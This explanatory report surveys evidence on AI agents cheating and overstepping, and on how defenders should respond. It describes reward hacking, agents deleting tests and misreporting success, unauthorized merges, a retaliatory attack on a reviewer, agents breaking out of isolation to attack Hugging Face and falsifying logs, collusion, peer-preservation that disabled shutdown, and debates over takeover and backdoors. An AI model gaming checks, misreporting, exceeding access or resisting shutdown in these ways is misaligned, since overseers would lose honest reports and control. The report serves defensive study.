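Most measurements concern reward hacking, in which an AI gets credit for a task by exploiting a flaw in how people measure success. The AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which measures how often 20 models do this when they work as agents. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one example, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

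| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

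Four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, scored between 16.6% and 44.1%. These estimates are imprecise, and the true rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. Small differences between the best models could therefore be due to chance, but the gap between the best and worst is far too large for that. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself, although it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. The models ranked differently in its prompt injection tests, where Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest, so the model that cheats least is not necessarily the hardest for an attacker to hijack.

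Cheating is more common on difficult cybersecurity tasks. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 such tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. With no instruction against cheating, 37.1% of passes involved it, such as by looking up a published solution. The strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden behaviors and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed at least one task by cheating. Some of the cheating also shifted from searching the web to probing the test's own infrastructure, which is worse behavior in an agent that guards a network.

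Earlier audits had found much less cheating. Kouremetis cites one by the US standards agency NIST that detected it in 0.3% of the logs from a cyber benchmark, though NIST warned that its tool may have missed cases. Asking a model whether it cheated is not reliable either. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when Britain's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cyber tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it.

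Some apparent cheating comes from ambiguous instructions. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told an earlier Astra model that he was testing its ability to play chess. The model used a chess program in all 20 games and never disclosed this. When he added a file defining "your own ability" as relying on its own reasoning, it used the program in none of five games. Five games are too few to show that the problem is gone, since a model that cheated 45% of the time would have about a 5% chance of playing all five honestly. But the result shows that a single definition can greatly change a model's behavior. A hospital can define its terms before an attack, but it is unlikely to think of every term that will matter.

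### Agents that exceed their permissions

Evidence from real work is thinner, but it includes agents evading the human review that keeps AI patching safe. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 sessions from a public dataset and from the research group Transluce's own use of coding agents. Severe evasion of monitoring and severe misreporting of success each appeared in about 2% of sessions. Some agents merged code into a project's main version without authorization or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it. One deleted a test it could not convert, then announced that it had converted the set. At these rates, a team that runs 50 sessions a week would see about one severe case of each kind per week.

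Collections of incidents show what can go wrong but not how often, because nobody counts the sessions in which nothing goes wrong. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the evaluation group METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent overstepped its task and deceived someone about it. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 unverified reports from users. An AI classifier labeled 622 of them as destructive actions and 237 as unauthorized access, and rated 121 as severe.

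An agent can also have dangerous permissions without misusing them. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes three developers who had turned off approvals because constant confirmations slowed them down. Their agents could also reach the company's live databases. During ordinary debugging, two of the agents deleted tables from those databases. Both were temporary tables the developers had just created, so the company lost nothing, but no control would have stopped the agents from deleting a table of customer records. The paper proposes read-only access by default, with separate approval for deletions.

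AI agents can also pressure the people who review their code. Anthropic (2026) describes an autonomous agent that published a personal attack on a maintainer of matplotlib, a charting library, to make him reverse his decision to reject its code. A volunteer who expects this kind of retaliation may find it easier to approve the next patch than to reject it.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

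Plans such as Britain's Cyber Shield would have many agents share what they learn, so a defender needs to know how agents behave in groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this question with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy particular tests and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

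Agents working in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' code. The record usually showed whether the system had accepted or rejected each submission. The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model Vaid used most. These results come from several experiments, so small differences between rows may not mean much.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
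| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a warning from an honest agent | 82% |
| An accepted cheat that an audit had later reversed | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| An unlabeled cheat, with a warning from an honest agent | 20% |

Catching cheats did not stop other agents from cheating. The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Other agents can take a cheat as permission, but it also shows them a method that works. Removing the cheat from the record might help more than marking it as rejected, though Vaid did not test this.

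Agents sometimes cheated without being given an example. In one comparison, 30 of 68 agents cheated when the instructions mentioned that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 when the instructions omitted that sentence. A company that tells its security agents that a closed alert counts as a success may similarly encourage them to cheat.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbors, and planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The share of all agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the following rounds, but it stayed at 12% when Vaid planted honest agents that posted warnings. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem, so the behavior does not always spread.

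Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Anthropic model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so how the models rank may depend on the setting. All the tasks involved programming, the researcher planted the first cheat in most experiments, and about 80% of the agents ran on one model, so the percentages may not carry over to a hospital's network. They are still a good reason to test security agents together as well as alone.

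### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious known case of agents exceeding their authority happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well several models could attack software. An agent passes a task by exploiting a flaw and retrieving hidden text as proof. Some tasks turned out to be impossible, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

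OpenAI intended to keep these agents off the internet and apart from one another, but both restrictions failed. By July 8, agents were exchanging messages on an improvised board, and from July 11 to 13 they attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, running code on dozens of its servers and obtaining some private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI traced it to its own models on July 20. By then the agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

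An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release carried out most of the breach. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, copying some private evaluation data into a public dataset. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had reduced their refusals and turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. It had also left out other protections, including the automatic review of agents' actions and the monitors that read their reasoning. OpenAI later found that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

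Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Many recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined because it might help the group and because they tended to help other agents. One agent hesitated over causing "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" until another agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorization. Others refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical".

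In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had been looking for the benchmark's solutions, but METR found that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Most had already obtained the hidden text by cheating, but they believed the scorer would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

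METR also found that agents had falsified parts of the records of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The falsifications it saw were small tests, but more sophisticated ones would be harder to detect. The investigators had to rely on often unreliable AI models for much of the reading, and OpenAI could remove nonpublic information from their report. Even so, the finding supports the Five Eyes advice to run agents where they cannot write to logs.

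OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not understand how serious this was. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI considered the break-in a failure of alignment as much as of security.

The company announced several changes:

- It quarantined the research model and paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on the latest models it planned to release. In late August its largest planned run was still on hold.
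- It now requires monitoring of the model's reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluation. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.
- It is isolating its test environments more strictly.
- It is training models to report impossible tasks or stop safely, and to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them.

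The Australian Signals Directorate similarly advised that organizations using agents should secure the messages between agents as well as the agents' tools and data.

### A test connected to the internet by mistake

On August 4, OpenAI (2026) disclosed a case that looks similar but is much weaker evidence about the model's trustworthiness. The security company Irregular was testing models by having them attack a fictional target. It told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and a model attacked the real website. The model did not have to escape the test environment, and it appears to have mistaken the site for part of the exercise. An aligned model could have made the same mistake, so the people who set up the test are mainly responsible for fixing the problem.

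OpenAI disclosed another case, in which Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access so they could download tools. The institute told the agents which simulated networks to attack, but not what they were allowed to do online. It later identified 19 events in which agents went too far, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*, reports that Anthropic's models were responsible for the others and that one agent tried to trick a person into running malicious code. Vague instructions may explain why an agent opened an account with an outside service, but they hardly excuse trying to deceive someone.

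### When a silent alarm counts as success

An agent that cheats to get a good score fails for a different reason than an agent with a hidden goal, which pursues something its developers did not intend and may behave perfectly until it has a chance to achieve it. METR saw no sign that the OpenAI agents were falsifying records to deceive people. Whenever the agents explained why they did it, their stated reason was to fool the scorer.

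The distinction between an AI that cheats and one with a hidden goal matters less to a hospital that judges its AI by whether the alarm has stopped. The AI can stop the alarm by removing the intruder, dismissing the alert, or switching off the sensor. A cheating AI might choose one of the last two because it is easier, and an AI with a hidden goal might do so to help the intruder. In both cases, the intruder keeps copying files and the staff see no alert.

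The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on 71 open problems. They correctly solved 37 in the first 57 minutes. Then one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader, and the method for exploiting it spread through the agents' shared library. Within 27 minutes, the grader had marked the remaining 34 as solved. Anyone watching only the number of solved problems would have thought the work was speeding up.

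Better measurement helps more against cheating than against hidden goals. If the hospital stages attacks and checks whether the AI removed the intruder, an AI that pursues a high score has a reason to do the job properly. An AI with a hidden goal could pass every staged attack and act on that goal only during a real one. The two problems may be connected, since Faisal reports Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training later showed more serious misalignment. At OpenAI, some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group.

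### Why a low rate is not a safety limit

GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 0.8% is an average. A model would get the same score if it cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. If a real attack resembled that one scenario, the relevant rate would be 20%. The OpenAI incident was similarly uneven. The 198 tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. For a defender, the equivalent would be an intrusion that the AI cannot stop with the tools it is allowed to use. Such intrusions are rare in ordinary work and in most tests, but a defense matters most when they happen.

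If an agent had an independent 0.8% chance of cheating on each task, it would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks. But copies of one model may not fail independently. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson) warns that misalignment might affect many copies at once. If 1,000 hospitals use the same model, an average failure rate of 0.8% could mean that about eight have a problem at any time. It could also mean that usually none do, but that one unusual attack causes the model to fail in all of them.

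Tests can also overstate the danger. After the incident, OpenAI found that models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym when run with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. A hospital that buys a finished product gets some of that protection. But OpenAI measured the improvement on a failure it already knew about, and the next failure may take a different form.

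A hospital that wants to let an AI isolate its records server should test the AI against more than routine attacks. It could put several copies of the AI on the same network, stage an intrusion that they cannot stop within their permissions, and have one copy propose switching off the alarm. The other copies should leave the alarm on and wake the on-call analyst.

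## Defending against human misuse and against misaligned AI

When a hospital stages an intrusion to test its defensive AI, it assumes that the AI has no reason to help the intruder. That assumption is usually safe when the threat is misuse, meaning harm done by people who use AI as a tool. If a gang uses AI to break into the hospital for money, the hospital's own AI gains nothing if the gang succeeds. The hospital's AI still needs to be hard to hijack and reliable, which includes not silencing alarms to earn a better score.

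This holds even if the gang uses the same model as the hospital. The gang can change its attack until its own copy no longer detects it, and the hospital's copy will then probably miss it too. But the hospital's copy is not helping the gang, so a different model, or an ordinary program that counts the files leaving a server, may still catch the theft.

A misaligned AI can be much more closely related to the defender than a human attacker is. For example, a company's AI agents might start copying themselves to outside servers while another copy of the same model guards the network. If training gave the agents a goal that makes escape useful, the guard probably has that goal too, and it may recognize the traffic without reporting it. The guard and the intruder may even be the same system, if one agent both writes the company's code and decides which warnings about the code reach people. A more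 accurate guard would not help, because it would only be better at identifying what to leave out of its reports.

So the attacker's relationship to the defender matters more than whether the attacker is a machine. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were acting against the intentions of their developer, OpenAI, but Hugging Face needed roughly the same defenses as against skilled human hackers. OpenAI had the harder job because it had to monitor its own models.

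### The dispute over *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a fictional forecast that researchers published in April 2025, describes an extreme case of the problem. In one of its endings, an American company called OpenBrain wrongly believes it has aligned its AI, and a misaligned AI takes control of the world and kills everyone. In July, Buterin replied that this ending was far from certain even if the rest of the story came true. He argued that if the world's strongest AI could turn forests and fields into factories by 2030, the second-strongest could fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters.

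In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025), who co-wrote the scenario, agreed that a friendly AI of similar strength could help people prepare for any particular weapon, but he doubted that such an AI would exist. The leading company might merge with its rivals or drive them out of business. People would then have to get any protective device from the misaligned AI or its derivatives. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, added that if any one defense would block a takeover, the AIs could fail to produce it or produce a poor version.

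That conclusion follows if all the best AIs are misaligned, people trust them with the research, and nobody else can do the work. The last condition is the least likely to hold for the defenses Buterin had in mind. Factories already make air filters, and anyone with a particle counter can test one. An AI could withhold a vaccine that no human would have thought of, but not a product already on sale. It could still advise a government to spend its money elsewhere, which would be harder to recognize as sabotage.

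Tom Davidson, who studies the risk of AI takeover, asked whether an AI could hold back research without being detected. He proposed that OpenBrain ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and separately ask human experts for 50. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had missed, that would be some evidence of misalignment, and the company could train the AI not to hold back. Davidson admitted that a company was unlikely to go to this much trouble.

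Kokotajlo replied that poor effort is hard to tell from ordinary neglect. He argued that if outside experts listed ten measures to stop OpenAI from gaining too much power, they might well find that the company was taking none of them. Few people would treat this as proof of bad intent, because there is no consensus on what the company ought to be doing. A misaligned AI could likewise work on many impressive defensive projects and neglect only the ones that would stop it. In the same discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, gave an example of ordinary neglect when he asked why nobody had prepared for chatbots encouraging delusions by building an AI to talk people out of them.

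A rough calculation supports Kokotajlo. If an honest AI would leave out 40% of the experts' 50 ideas because it ranks projects differently, it would omit about 20 on average, and 25 or more about one time in ten by chance alone. An AI that deliberately dropped the one project that could stop it would therefore not stand out.

But the company can benefit from the comparison without proving sabotage, by funding the missing project. Davidson's lists are a fairly good way to find defenses that people can think of and carry out, though they are a poor test of the AI's motives. Training the AI to stop holding back is riskier, since the AI might only learn which omissions people notice.

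Lukas Finnveden, another AI researcher, thought that Kokotajlo's comparison understated how much power a company has over its own AI. He thought OpenBrain's employees could put about as much pressure on their AI as the US government and civil society together could put on OpenAI. Kokotajlo accepted that a company would be in a different position if all its staff wanted these defenses and distrusted the AI. But in his scenario, the leaders trust the AI and only a few junior employees are suspicious. So the disagreement is partly about what AI can hide, and partly about whether anyone will look for it.

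A friendly rival AI might also arrive too late. Kokotajlo feared that defenders six months behind would lose, and he expected the extra work of aligning an AI to delay a company by more than three months. Davidson thought six months would matter little, because a takeover and the physical defenses against it would both take years. His argument is more convincing for physical defenses such as air filters than for software, because attackers' software can advance a great deal in two months, as exploit_agent showed.

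### Whether misaligned systems would cooperate

Finnveden argued that having several competing AI developers instead of one would not help if all their systems were misaligned, because superintelligent systems with different goals could still work together to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Davidson asked why they would not side with people instead. A single defector could expose all the others, and people could offer it a reward backed by courts and contracts. An AI that was lying and breaking the law to seize power would have trouble convincing its partners that it would keep its promises.

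Finnveden favored offering such deals but did not expect them to be reliable. He thought it less than 50% likely that people would credibly offer a large share of future resources, even if doing so would prevent a takeover. The AIs, by contrast, could avoid relying on promises by arranging for each to keep some bargaining power afterwards. People might also be unable to tell which AI's accusations were true. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, warned that even mathematical proofs from such a system could be poisoned. Davidson conceded that people might fail to pursue useful deals, but said that only a few people would have to agree to one and that an AI with modest wants would not need a large share.

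The researcher known as davidad holds a more hopeful view, described on The Cognitive Revolution's podcast page *Alignment with Awakening*. He expects aligned AIs to resemble one another and rogue AIs to go wrong in different ways. The aligned AIs could then use formal proofs to establish trust and form a defensive coalition. That might well give them an advantage, but different goals alone would not stop the rogue AIs from working together, because groups with different goals often cooperate against a common opponent.

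Experiments show that current models can cooperate without being told to. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, had AI agents set prices for competing sellers. Two patient agents, which aimed for long-term profit, settled on prices 22% above the competitive level. The table shows how the markup changed with the mix of agents.

| Agents setting prices | Markup over the competitive price |
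|---|---|
| Two patient language models | 22% |
| One larger and one smaller language model, both patient | 21% |
| One patient and one short-sighted language model | 10% |
| Two language models, one with less market data | 7% |
| A patient language model and a simpler learning program that keeps adapting | 8% |
| Three patient language models | 36% |
| Five patient language models | 3% |

These agents were fixing prices and had profits to gain, so the results may not carry over to collusion in an attack on a hospital. Still, the results suggest that a defender should not rely on a smaller version of a model to check the larger one. Giving the two models different objectives and information, or using a different kind of program as the checker, looks more promising.

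Replacing one of two colluding agents may not end the collusion. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested pairs of agents that had to check each other's work under a rule they could not satisfy, while a reward favored acceptance. Once a pair was colluding, Cahyono replaced one agent. With the reward still in place, the new pair colluded too, even when the replacement was a different model. Without the reward, the replacement never accepted unverified work, but the remaining agent still did so in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. Wiping the agents' memory ended the collusion in every case, as did repairing the fault that had made honest checking impossible. After the repair, the agents rejected faulty work as reliably as new agents did. A hospital whose security agents approve each other's closed alerts without checking them should therefore look for a rule the agents cannot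 follow before it buys another model.

Incentives do not explain every case. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that eight leading models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, acted to protect another model without being told to. The researchers had only told them about past interactions with it. Some models then introduced errors into their answers, disabled shutdown mechanisms or tried to copy model weights. Rates of such behavior reached 99% in some conditions and were higher when the other model had been cooperative. The researchers' suggested explanations include a general aversion to harming other agents (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

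If that explanation is correct, it would also be a problem for defense against human misuse. If a criminal's AI agent is in a hospital's network, the hospital's AI might hesitate to shut it down even though the two share no plan. The experiments used models that had some information about each other's history, so they do not show that an AI would protect one it had no information about. A hospital could test for this by staging attacks, making the intruder recognizably an AI agent in only some of them, and comparing the results.

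### Good AIs that cannot act

Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that even if at least one powerful AI is aligned, good AIs would fail to protect the world in many scenarios. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle about as wide a range of tasks as people can.) His reasons are that attack may be easier than defense, people may not trust the good AIs, resources are limited, and some bad AIs have to be prevented from existing at all.

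When an AI asks for control of the power grid to stop an attack, operators cannot tell whether it is an aligned AI responding to a real attack or a misaligned AI that has invented one. As long as that is true, the Five Eyes rule against giving agents broad access is sensible, but an organization that follows it will also hold back an aligned agent in an emergency. Better evidence of alignment would help, as would preparing narrow powers in advance, such as permission to disconnect one substation for ten minutes.

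Even with a working defense, a defender can lose to an opponent with more resources. Kokotajlo points out that France could protect its power grid from superintelligent hackers and still lose to a robot army built by the world's largest economies. He also doubts that protecting potential victims can always replace catching attackers, since societies deal with murder by catching murderers rather than by giving everyone body armor.

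The law constrains a defending AI most when it pursues an attacker. An attacking AI can run on stolen computers in 20 countries, pay people from hacked accounts and blackmail a technician. A hospital's AI may disconnect the hospital's own machines, but it generally cannot legally break into the attacker's servers to delete the attacking AI. The police have wider powers, but mostly within their own country and after someone has broken a law. They might have no grounds to act against an AI that gained influence only by persuading people.

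Human criminals have the same advantage, and defenders cope because acting legally also has benefits. The hospital can buy equipment openly, call the police and ask a hosting company to shut down a server, while the attacker has to stay hidden. Defenders are worse off against an AI that can copy itself to a new machine faster than a court can issue an order. Letting the defending AI break the law would reduce this disadvantage but require far more trust in it. Agreements that let hosting companies disconnect a server within minutes would speed up the response without giving the AI new powers.

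Byrnes considers better cybersecurity, global coordination and a more resilient society unlikely to solve these problems. The remaining options on his list are extreme: forcibly preventing anyone from creating AGI, using friendly AIs that do not accept human correction, or building a massive defense system after an AI catastrophe. He thinks none of them is likely to happen. His pessimism is easier to accept for superintelligent attackers than for the agents that exist now. OpenAI's later monitors are ordinary security measures of the kind Byrnes expects to fall short, yet they would have warned of the break-in at Hugging Face.

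### How much a different model adds

A defender can try to avoid sharing the attacker's flaws by using a model from another developer, but different models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer. On questions that both got wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that models acting as judges give higher scores to models that resemble them, even after allowing for accuracy.

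Adding more models brings quickly diminishing returns. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how sentences relate to each other. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of *r*, they carry about as much information as

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. The measured correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. Independent judges would almost never have been unanimously wrong. People often disagree about these sentences too, so security alerts with clearer answers may produce less overlap.

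The average correlation can also hide the cases that matter most, in which every model fails. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 math problems. Every model failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), about twice as many as pairwise correlations predicted. No method of choosing among the models' answers could have solved those problems. Similarly, an attack that every available model misses would get past a defender who used them all.

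For two models, the effect is easy to calculate. If they miss a fraction *p* and *q* of attacks, and their errors have correlation *r*, both miss

*pq* + *r*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

of them. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used this relationship to study 15 open-weight models judging whether claims were true. When they read the models' internal activity with simple classifiers, the error correlation was 0.36 for models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. At those values, two security models that each miss 10% of attacks would both miss 4.2% if they came from one family and 3.3% if they did not. Keeping the same family but choosing a second model that misses only 5% would do slightly better, at 2.9%. In the study itself, changing families barely reduced the rate at which both models accepted a false claim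 (from 9.8% to 8.9%), while individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. A defender should therefore test particular pairs instead of trusting that different brands will fail differently.

Imperfect diversity can still be useful. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) used coding agents to repeat a 1986 experiment in which programmers independently wrote software for deciding whether to launch a missile interceptor. The agents wrote 48 versions, which the researchers ran on a million test cases. Two or more versions failed together in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected by chance. These shared failures often occurred where the specification was difficult or ambiguous. Yet when three versions voted, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and 68% of the possible trios never failed.

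These measurements concern honest mistakes, so they are weak evidence of how often two models would hide the same attack on purpose. Gorbett and colleagues propose a test that illustrates the difference. They ask each model about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is larger than 72 and whether it is smaller. If a model accepts both, the tester can tell that it is wrong about one of them without knowing the correct answer. But a model that lies deliberately would consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, and so pass the test.

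Using AI systems from rival developers helps protect against hidden goals if at least one of the systems has none. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a flaw in current training methods makes every developer's AI misaligned, and that otherwise each AI has an independent 20% chance of being misaligned. The chance that all of them are misaligned is then 24% with one developer, 8.8% with two and 5.8% with three, and it never falls below 5% however many are added. The second developer provides most of the benefit, and with three developers, most of the remaining risk comes from the shared flaw.

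Nobody knows the real figures. Cheating rates varied widely in Gray Swan's tests, which suggests that developers' choices affect behavior. But Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined seven alignment techniques and tentatively concluded that they share many ways of failing. Several might fail, for example, if AI systems learn early in training to pretend to be aligned. Ten independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases, but if the same conditions defeat them all, they would fail together once in ten. Developers that rely on the same techniques therefore give a defender less protection than the number of developers suggests.

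A weaker model is useful because it is less able to plan and conceal sabotage, and people may have years of experience with it. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* argues more generally that people can use advanced AI for safety without trusting it. A weak model can check whether a stronger agent's report matches the server's records, or hold a transfer until a person has looked at it. It will miss attacks that are too subtle for it, so it works best when the stronger agent has to explain each risky action in terms the weak model can check. Weakness also does not guarantee loyalty, since Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was among the models that protected their peers.

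The table sets out what a defender's AI needs against each adversary.

| Adversary | Reliability and resistance to hijacking | Independence from the attacker | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals | Essential | Useful if they can rehearse on the same model | Enough to do the job and report honestly |
| A hostile state | Essential, against a patient and skilled attacker | The state must not have altered the model | Enough to do the job and report honestly |
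| A misaligned AI with no ties to the defender | Essential | Different blind spots, and no reluctance to stop another AI | Enough not to join the attacker |
| A misaligned AI with similar training | Essential, but not enough | A checker with different training and information | Strong evidence that it does not share the attacker's goal |
| The defender's own AI | Cannot make up for misalignment | The AI must not control the alarms or records about itself | Essential for any power that nobody else can check or stop |
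| Several misaligned AIs working together | Essential, but not enough | At least one capable system outside the group | Essential in that system, with evidence that people can judge |

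## Where a model comes from and whether its vendor can be trusted

A defender who expects attacks from a hostile state needs to know that the state has not altered the defender's AI. The evidence is the model's provenance, a record of who trained it, what data they used, and who has altered it since. Provenance covers only the past, but a government that buys AI also depends on what the vendor does after the sale. The vendor may change the model, read what the government sends it, or stop supplying the model.

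### What a buyer has to trust

Suppose a health ministry buys an AI to guard its hospitals' networks. The model learned from billions of web pages, and an attacker may have written some of them. The developer's staff decided how to train it, and the country they live in may be able to force them to help its spies. An intruder could also have swapped the file containing the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, while it was being delivered.

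Most of the strongest models run on their vendors' servers. The vendor, or anyone who breaks into those servers, can read the hospitals' logs and change the model's standing instructions without altering its weights. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began telling users about "white genocide" in South Africa when they had asked about other things. xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process and changed Grok's instructions without authorization.

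Updates are another risk because each new version is in effect a new model that the ministry has not tested. The ministry also depends on the vendor continuing to sell.

### Kaspersky and SolarWinds

Governments faced much the same problem with antivirus software, which reads every file on a computer, runs with high privileges, receives constant updates and may send suspicious files to its maker. In September 2017, the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove the products of Kaspersky, a Moscow company. The department cited ties between some Kaspersky officials and Russian intelligence, and Russian laws that let the security services demand a company's help. Congress soon extended the ban to the whole federal government, and in 2024 the Commerce Department banned sales to anyone in the United States.

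The government never published proof that Kaspersky had sabotaged a customer. Kaspersky denied helping any government to spy, moved some of its data processing to Switzerland and invited outsiders to inspect its source code. Inspection could not settle whether the software could be trusted, because an update could change it the next day. In September 2024, for example, as Kaspersky was leaving the American market, an update removed its antivirus from many customers' machines and installed another company's product, which surprised some of them.

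By this precedent, a maker's jurisdiction can be reason enough to exclude a security tool. The precedent applies fairly directly to a Chinese model running on servers in China. It is weaker for an open-weight Chinese model that the ministry has downloaded, because Beijing cannot read the hospitals' logs or push an update to a file on the ministry's own machines. The remaining risk is that the developer trained harmful behavior into the model before publishing it.

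Checking jurisdiction also won't reveal an intruder in a friendly vendor's systems. SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software monitors networks. Hackers, whom the US government identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, put a program on the server that built Orion. When a build started, the program swapped one source file for a version with a backdoor, then restored the original afterwards. Developers who looked at the stored source code would have seen nothing wrong. On customers' machines, the backdoor waited up to two weeks before contacting the hackers. Thousands of customers received it, but by the White House's count the hackers went further into only nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. Limiting their targets helped them stay hidden for most of 2020. The security company FireEye exposed them after noticing an unfamiliar phone registered to an employee's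 account.

### What a signature proves

A vendor can sign a model much as it signs other software, by signing a hash of the weights, which is a short fingerprint of the whole file. The ministry then recomputes the hash and checks the signature. If an intruder has changed even one of the model's billions of numbers, the hashes will not match.

A signature check proves that whoever holds the key signed this exact file. It would have detected tampering with Orion on its way to a customer, but SolarWinds itself signed the version with the backdoor. Customers can't run this check on a hosted model because they never receive the file.

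A component list records what went into a product. For a model, it might name the datasets, the software libraries and any earlier model that the developer started from. The earlier model deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a "sovereign" model built on foreign open weights inherits whatever is in them. If researchers later find that a dataset was poisoned, a ministry can check the list to see whether its model used that dataset. But the list is only the developer's own statement, and an entry such as "web pages, 2025" doesn't show what the pages contained.

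Neither document predicts how the model will behave, and testing can miss a backdoor. If the trigger is twelve random letters, a tester who tried a million combinations a second would need about 3,000 years to try them all. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed how a malicious trainer could add a backdoor to a classifier that is triggered only when tiny changes to an input encode a valid digital signature. They proved that, without the trainer's key, finding a single such input is as hard as forging a signature. Someone who could inspect the model's internals might still notice the part that checks the signature, although for some simple kinds of network the paper also constructs backdoors that resist inspection.

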